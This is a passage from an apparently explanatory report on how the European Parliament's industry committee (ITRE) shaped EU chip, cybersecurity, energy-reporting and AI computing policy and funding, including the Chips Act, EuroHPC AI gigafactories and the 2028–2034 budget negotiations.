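The Commission proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage that had halted car production. JURI and IMCO disputed ITRE's claim to lead on the file, as the committees had disputed each other's claims to the AI Act. This time the leaders of the political groups chose ITRE, confirming it as lead committee on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *‘Chips Act’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee*. ITRE had a stronger claim than on the AI Act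 because the proposal dealt mainly with industrial policy and research.

Dan Nica, a Romanian Socialist, was the rapporteur. Parliament approved the law in July 2023 by 587 votes to 10, with 38 abstentions. It has three parts:

- The Chips for Europe Initiative pays for research, design tools and pilot lines, where companies test new manufacturing methods before building a factory.
- Factories that are the first of their kind in Europe can get faster permits, and governments can more easily justify subsidising them.
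- The Commission and governments monitor supply. In a crisis, the Commission can require subsidised factories to give priority to orders for essential sectors.

The Commission expected the plan to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030. Only €3.3 billion of that was to come from the EU budget for the research initiative, an amount Parliament's negotiators defended in the trilogue. Much of the rest depended on national subsidies and company investment. Parliament had less say over the Chips Joint Undertaking, the partnership that spends most of the research money, because the Council created it under the consultation procedure. Eva Maydell, ITRE's rapporteur on the Joint Undertaking, had also drafted the committee's opinion on the AI Act.

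The EU aims to make 20 per cent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that this was very unlikely. It cited the Commission's own forecast that Europe's share would grow only from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030. Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach the target, because production elsewhere is growing too. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the expected funding and had little power to coordinate the rest. Three months later, Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany, the plan's largest project.

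Even a higher market share might not help AI developers much. The subsidised factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building in Dresden with three European companies will mostly make chips for cars and industrial equipment. Its processes are several generations behind those used for the processors that train large AI models. European developers will still depend on chips from Asia, most of them designed in the United States.

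On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed the Chips Act 2.0 to replace the 2023 Act. In its *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the Commission acknowledged that the EU still depends on other countries for advanced manufacturing and chip design, and promised support for advanced production. The European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* gives the growth in worldwide demand caused by AI as one reason for the proposal. Parliament, the Council and the Commission aim to adopt the new law by mid-2027. Until then, the 2023 Act applies.

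### How the Cyber Resilience Act can count towards the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most software and devices that can connect to a network. Nicola Danti, an Italian member of Renew, led the work for ITRE, and Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions. Members added smart home assistants, home security cameras and biometric readers to the list of "important" products, which face stricter checks.

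Some of these products are also high-risk AI systems. A camera that identifies people by their faces, for example, could fall under both laws. Without a link between them, its manufacturer would have to prove twice that it was secure. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act provides a shortcut, which works as follows:

1. The manufacturer establishes that both laws apply to the product.
2. It assesses the security risks, including those specific to AI, such as an attacker tampering with the training data.
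3. It designs the product to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's technical requirements. These include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.
4. It sets up a process for finding and repairing vulnerabilities after the sale.
5. In its declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product meets EU law, it demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity in Article 15 of the AI Act.
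6. The product then counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of the AI Act. The manufacturer must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness separately.

The fifth step limits how much work the shortcut saves a manufacturer. A camera that resists ordinary hacking but not attacks on its AI model would not qualify, so the shortcut reduces paperwork more than security work. The inspection usually follows the AI Act's procedure. But if that procedure would let the manufacturer check its own work, the cybersecurity of some important and critical products must be checked under the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure.

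Many high-risk systems cannot use the shortcut. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own security rules. It also generally excludes software that runs only as an online service, so a hiring tool that employers use through a website would probably have to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement directly.

In its opinion on the AI Act, ITRE had asked for security patches throughout a product's lifetime. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. The AI omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to the same month, so companies under both acts can prepare for them together.

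### ENISA and its new mandate

ITRE is responsible for Parliament's relations with the cybersecurity agency ENISA, but national governments and the Commission hold the seats on the agency's management board. The committee can question the candidate for executive director before the appointment and invite the director to hearings later. ITRE has the most influence when the EU rewrites the agency's mandate, as it did in the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. That law made ENISA permanent and gave it the job of preparing European security certificates.

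ENISA's work on AI has been mainly advisory. In 2020 it mapped the threats to AI systems, and in 2021 it published guidance on protecting machine-learning algorithms. In a 2023 report on technical standards, it found that general security standards could deal with many of the risks to AI, but that companies needed guidance on applying them. It also has a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum.

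Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act could help AI providers, because a high-risk system with a suitable one counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement to the extent that the certificate covers it. But the EU adopted its first certification scheme only in January 2024, almost five years after the Cybersecurity Act, and designed it for technology products in general.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and help ransomware victims, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. The proposal would also create an EU framework for the security of technology supply chains. Parliament's researchers thought the Commission had made a strong case for reform but found gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity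 Act impact assessment gaps*.

The Greens took the cybersecurity file in ITRE, and Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the group, became rapporteur, according to Stieffatre in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Tar and Newman (2026) report in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that the committee planned to vote in January 2027, before a plenary vote in March.

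ENISA's role also depends on the digital omnibus. The Commission wants companies to report security incidents through a single EU portal that ENISA would run. At present, a company may have to report the same attack under several laws. The Council prefers national portals, as White noted, which would give ENISA a smaller role. ITRE has a say in both negotiations, so it can try to keep the two texts consistent.

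### Energy reporting by data centres

Niels Fuglsang, a Danish Socialist, led ITRE's work on the revised Energy Efficiency Directive. Parliament wanted the EU to cut its final energy use in 2030 by 14.5 per cent compared with earlier projections, but settled for 11.7 per cent. The main new measure for AI was a requirement that data centres report their energy use.

The reporting duty applies to centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, except those used for defence and civil protection. Large AI data centres far exceed this threshold. Each year operators must report their electricity and water consumption, their use of renewable energy and waste heat, and the amount of data they store and process. Data centres with an energy input above one megawatt must also use their waste heat, for example to warm homes, unless this is technically or economically unfeasible.

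The first reports were due in September 2024, four months later than planned, and covered only part of the sector. They could not show how much electricity AI uses, because operators do not have to separate AI from other computing. The public also sees only totals, since the Commission keeps the figures for individual centres confidential. A town considering a new data centre therefore cannot use the EU database to compare the operator's existing sites. In 2025 the Commission announced plans for a rating scheme that would make such comparisons easier.

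## How has ITRE shaped EU funding and computing power for AI?

ITRE has had more influence over how the EU spends money on AI than over how much it spends. The committee writes Parliament's position on the main research and technology programmes, but national governments have most of the power over their budgets. Parliament has no veto over decisions on the EU's supercomputers, and when the Council approved "AI gigafactories" in January 2026, it left out ITRE's main condition on research money.

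### How the EU makes a spending programme

The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. The Commission proposes a long-term budget, known as the multiannual financial framework, along with a law for each programme. The framework sets a ceiling for each broad area of spending. Governments must agree on it unanimously, and Parliament can approve or reject it but not amend it.

Parliament and the Council negotiate most programme laws as equals, so ITRE can change what a programme is for, who may apply, how evaluators judge applications and how the money is split between the programme's parts. Each law also states a total budget, which has to fit under the overall spending ceiling. The Commission then writes the detailed work programmes and calls for proposals, so ITRE does not choose projects.

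Parliament and the Council jointly adopt the regulation that establishes the EU's research programme. A second law describes the research in more detail, and the Council only has to consult Parliament before deciding on it.

Parliament's veto over the long-term budget is its best means of getting more money, though the veto belongs to the whole assembly, not to ITRE. Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members told António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, that they would not approve the next long-term budget unless it was bigger. Parliament has more say over each year's budget, but it can move only small sums. For 2027 it won an extra €300 million for research, transport, border management and several other areas, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). That is about 0.15 per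 cent of the year's commitments.

### The programmes for 2021 to 2027

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is by far the largest of the three programmes that matter most for AI, with an initial budget of €95.5 billion. It funds university research on AI, start-ups through the European Innovation Council, and joint projects between companies and research institutes, including a partnership on AI, data and robotics. The Commission proposed about €84 billion in 2018 prices, and ITRE wanted €120 billion. The final sum was about €85 billion in the same prices. Parliament obtained €4 billion of that in the talks on the long-term budget, where it had a veto, so ITRE's own negotiations on the programme law did little to raise the total. In 2024, governments cut about €2 billion from the programme to pay for other priorities.

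The Digital Europe Programme helps companies and public bodies use technology that already exists. Of its original €7.6 billion, about €2.1 billion was for AI. The AI strand supports shared data sets and testing facilities where firms can try out AI in hospitals, farms, factories and cities. Members wanted ethical safeguards attached to the money, and the law requires the Commission to write ethical requirements into the strand's work programmes. ITRE later helped shrink the strand through the Chips Act, which moved about €400 million of its budget to semiconductors.

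The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP) has hardly any money of its own. It steers funds from 11 existing programmes towards clean, biological and digital technologies, including AI, and gives good projects a seal that helps them find other funding. The Commission asked for €10 billion of new money in 2023. ITRE and the budgets committee, which jointly led Parliament's work on the proposal, wanted €13 billion. Governments agreed to €1.5 billion, all of it for the European Defence Fund, so civilian AI projects got the seal and easier access to existing funds, but no new money.

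ITRE also led on the Digital Decade programme, whose 2030 targets include having at least 75 per cent of EU companies use AI, cloud computing or data analytics. About 55 per cent did so in 2023. The target is a poor measure of AI use, because a company that rents cloud services and uses no AI counts towards it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier.

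### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

Few European universities or start-ups can afford a computer powerful enough to train a large AI model. To address this, the EU, participating countries and industry associations pool money to buy supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC has deployed 12, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

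The Council creates and amends EuroHPC under Articles 187 and 188 of the EU treaty, which require it only to consult Parliament. Parliament adopted its opinion on the first EuroHPC regulation in July 2018 by 599 votes to 37, but Agence Europe noted that the opinion carried "very little weight". Ministers had reached their own agreement a few days earlier.

EuroHPC's supercomputers at first served mainly scientists. In January 2024 the Commission proposed opening them to AI start-ups and adding computers designed for AI. ITRE led for Parliament, with Maria da Graça Carvalho, a Portuguese EPP member, as rapporteur, and Parliament backed the change by 525 votes to 32, with 21 abstentions, according to Parltrack. The committee's amendments included a definition of an AI-dedicated supercomputer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. The Council adopted the amended regulation in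 June 2024.

The result was the AI Factories, each of which combines computing time on an EU-supported supercomputer with help from specialists. Small firms can use the service free of charge. EuroHPC chose seven sites in December 2024 and 12 more in 2025. It now oversees these 19 factories and 13 "antennas", which give companies in other places remote access to a factory.

### What ITRE asked for on gigafactories

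The AI Factories are too small for the most ambitious models, as Parliament's researchers and ministers agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) describes the best factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models". Because of this limit, the Commission had proposed gigafactories in July 2025, with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful factory.

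Borys Budka, ITRE's chair, handled the EuroHPC regulation himself. The committee voted on 20 November 2025, and Parliament adopted its opinion on 17 December by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council adopted the regulation a month later, and Bonini (2026) reported in *EU Council paves way for the creation of artificial intelligence gigafactory* that it would take effect on 20 January.

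| Subject | Parliament's opinion | Regulation adopted by the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | More than 100,000 advanced AI processors | Enough capacity for very large models, with no number |
| Horizon Europe money | Only for buying computing time for research projects | May pay for equipment or computing time |
| EU contribution to EuroHPC | Up to €3.97 billion | Up to €4.12 billion |
| Companies from countries outside EuroHPC | Excluded in principle, with case-by-case exceptions | Restricted or excluded where they could harm EU interests |

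The second row shows the most important disagreement. Horizon Europe exists to fund research, and ITRE did not want the programme's money spent on building commercial data centres. Parliament's text would have used that money to buy computing time in advance, and only for Horizon projects. Parliament also argued that a guaranteed customer would make it easier for the builders to raise private finance. However, a start-up without a Horizon grant could not have used this share of the computing time.

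The Commission confirmed in March 2026 that this amendment "was not taken up". Its reply, *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026), supported the Parliament amendments that also appeared in the Council's position. That overlap is weak evidence of ITRE's influence, since ministers may have reached the same wording independently.

The Council was more generous than Parliament on funding, allowing an extra €130 million from the Digital Europe Programme and €20 million from the Connecting Europe Facility. Both texts set aside €160 million of Horizon Europe funding for quantum research, though Parliament wanted a stricter ban on moving that money to other uses.

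The two institutions also described the purpose of the machines differently. Parliament's text referred to progress towards artificial general intelligence "matching human capabilities" and to the new risks it might bring to society. The Council's version mentions neither and refers instead to AI that can handle "highly complex and diverse tasks". It does allow free computing time for European projects that develop open frontier models, and EuroHPC would choose these projects through a competition.

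### Who pays for a gigafactory

The EU can cover up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy computing time of the same value. One or more participating countries must at least match that contribution. The consortium of companies and investors that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion, for example, the EU could contribute up to €510 million. If governments contributed the same amount, the consortium would pay almost €2 billion for the equipment. The EU and the governments each receive computing time in proportion to what they put in.

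Investors were interested in AI gigafactories from the start. A 2025 call for expressions of interest drew 76 non-binding responses, which proposed 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025).

EuroHPC opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The EU and national governments offer up to €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Eighteen countries have signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reported that up to four projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. The EU would therefore provide at most €5 billion,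 half of the maximum public funding.

The tender partly resembles what ITRE wanted, because EuroHPC and the governments will buy computing time instead of paying for part of the machines. But they have not reserved that time for Horizon projects.

Bids were originally due on 12 November, but EuroHPC extended the deadline a week before that date. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so even on the original schedule some might not open until the second half of 2028.

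Funding for the gigafactories is less certain than the tender suggests, because EuroHPC expects most of the public money to come from the long-term EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments and Parliament have not yet agreed. ITRE could not veto the gigafactory regulation, but it has strong influence over the programme laws that may have to fund the sites.

The gigafactories will also depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can obtain chips, according to Quartz (2026). The Commission expects the new sites and the existing factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

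### The resolution on technological sovereignty

ITRE's most disputed own-initiative report of this term covered dependence on foreign suppliers. The rapporteur was Sarah Knafo, a French member of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group. Her February 2025 draft made six recommendations, including protecting strategic infrastructure and relying less on technology from outside Europe.

The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens shared that general aim but did not want a far-right member to write Parliament's policy on it. Their joint amendments replaced the draft with their own text, built around 21 elements ranging from fibre and 6G networks to the cloud, according to Euronews (2025). Agence Europe's *MEPs oust far-right from final report on technological sovereignty* reports that ITRE adopted this "counter-report" on 3 June 2025. Knafo remained the rapporteur in name but could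 not keep a draft that most of the committee rejected.

The committee estimated that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, the committee called for large investments, a common industrial policy and a "European Digital Public Infrastructure" covering everything from chips and networks to cloud services and AI. Members also warned against depending on a single provider.

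Parliament voted on the report on 22 January 2026, more than seven months after the committee. It passed by 471 votes to 68, with 71 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*. Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of Renew who spoke for the four groups in committee, had suggested that the Commission study the text before it proposed new digital laws. But the Commission was already preparing the most relevant law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. It had announced the act in April 2025, two months before ITRE's vote, with the aim of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The resolution could therefore add to existing pressure for a European cloud policy.

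### The budget for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to reorganise most of this funding. In July 2025 it proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would merge 14 existing instruments, including the Digital Europe Programme, under one set of rules. The fund would have four "windows", including one for digital technology. The next Horizon Europe, often called FP10 because it would be the tenth programme in its line, would remain separate but closely tied to the fund.

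ITRE voted on both on 10 November 2026 and asked for more money for each.

| | Commission's proposal | ITRE's position |
|---|---|---|
| European Competitiveness Fund | €234.3 billion | €264.35 billion |
| Maximum guarantee under InvestEU, which reduces risk for lenders | €70 billion | €150 billion |
| Horizon Europe (FP10) | €175 billion | €200 billion |

The fund passed by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). Members also wanted a reserve of about €10 billion for unforeseen needs. The research programme had wider support, passing by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. In both cases, the decision to open negotiations was more divisive, with 26 members opposing negotiations on the fund.

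It is hard to tell how much of this would go to AI. The Commission proposed roughly €50 billion for the digital window, but that has to cover many technologies, and later work programmes would decide AI's share. ITRE's rapporteurs on the fund, Christian Ehler (a German EPP member) and Dan Nica, tried to set the amounts more firmly in their April 2026 draft. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, welcomed the draft's clearer allocation of money to digital priorities.

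The Council has moved more slowly on funding amounts than on the rules. Governments aimed to settle a partial position on the fund by June 2026 and continued working on it in the second half of the year. National leaders discussed the long-term budget in October and adopted conclusions on it, according to the European Council (2026). The Brussels Times reported in November, in *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), that negotiations on Horizon Europe cannot begin until governments have a mandate that includes overall funding levels. ITRE's figures are therefore starting positions for negotiation, and the experience of 2018 to 2020 suggests that the final figures will be closer to the Commission's.

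### Should the fund steer research?

ITRE and the Commission disagree most about the second pillar of Horizon Europe, which pays for joint projects between companies, universities and research institutes. The Commission wants to tie these projects to the fund's priorities, so that the EU can support a technology from the laboratory to the factory. Currently, a team that has developed an AI system with a Horizon grant has to look for another programme, with different rules, to bring it to market.

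Ehler and Nica accepted the need for a connection but objected to the fund's managers running it. In their draft, experts would run the second pillar independently, and it would use the same headings as the fund so that projects could move from one to the other, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EP rapporteurs present draft report on the ECF* (2026). In November ITRE added a council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society, who would advise on priorities and how to divide the money, and help write the calls for proposals. René Repasi, the German Socialist rapporteur on the accompanying Council decision, argued that researchers are "best placed to judge" which questions have the most long-term potential.

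A Commission official replied that Parliament "misreads" the link between the two programmes, according to a Science|Business headline. The expert council would only advise, so it could not settle the argument by itself. If it favoured basic research on new AI methods while the fund's managers wanted more computing power for industry, somebody else would have to choose. The dispute over Horizon money for gigafactories raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and ITRE lost. ITRE is better placed this time because the Council needs Parliament's agreement on both the fund and the Horizon regulation.

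Members also disagree about where the money should go. The two rapporteurs wanted the fund to concentrate on fewer topics. Dan Barna of Renew, who drafted the regional development committee's opinion, wanted "excellence and geographical balance" to be essential criteria for every project. For AI these aims can conflict, because one very large computing site can train models that several smaller ones cannot, but it brings jobs and expertise to only one region.

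### Has EU money narrowed the investment gap?

A 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased its research funding for AI as planned. But the gap in total AI investment between the United States and the EU more than doubled from 2018 to 2020, leaving the EU more than €10 billion behind. EU grants had not attracted as much private money as the Commission had hoped, and the Commission had no system for monitoring how its investments contributed to AI across the EU.

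Those figures predate the AI Factories and most of the 2021–2027 programmes, so they cannot show whether the newer spending works better. They also cannot show how far behind Europe would have been without EU money. The difference in scale is still large. Private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 alone, according to Stanford University's AI Index, while the EU hopes to raise about €30 billion for all its gigafactories over several years.

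*Can the European Competitiveness Fund deliver?* (Lausberg, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's own budget experts, calculated that the fund and Horizon Europe would together take up about 30 per cent of the Commission's proposed long-term budget. It called this a substantial shift towards industrial policy but judged the amount insufficient.
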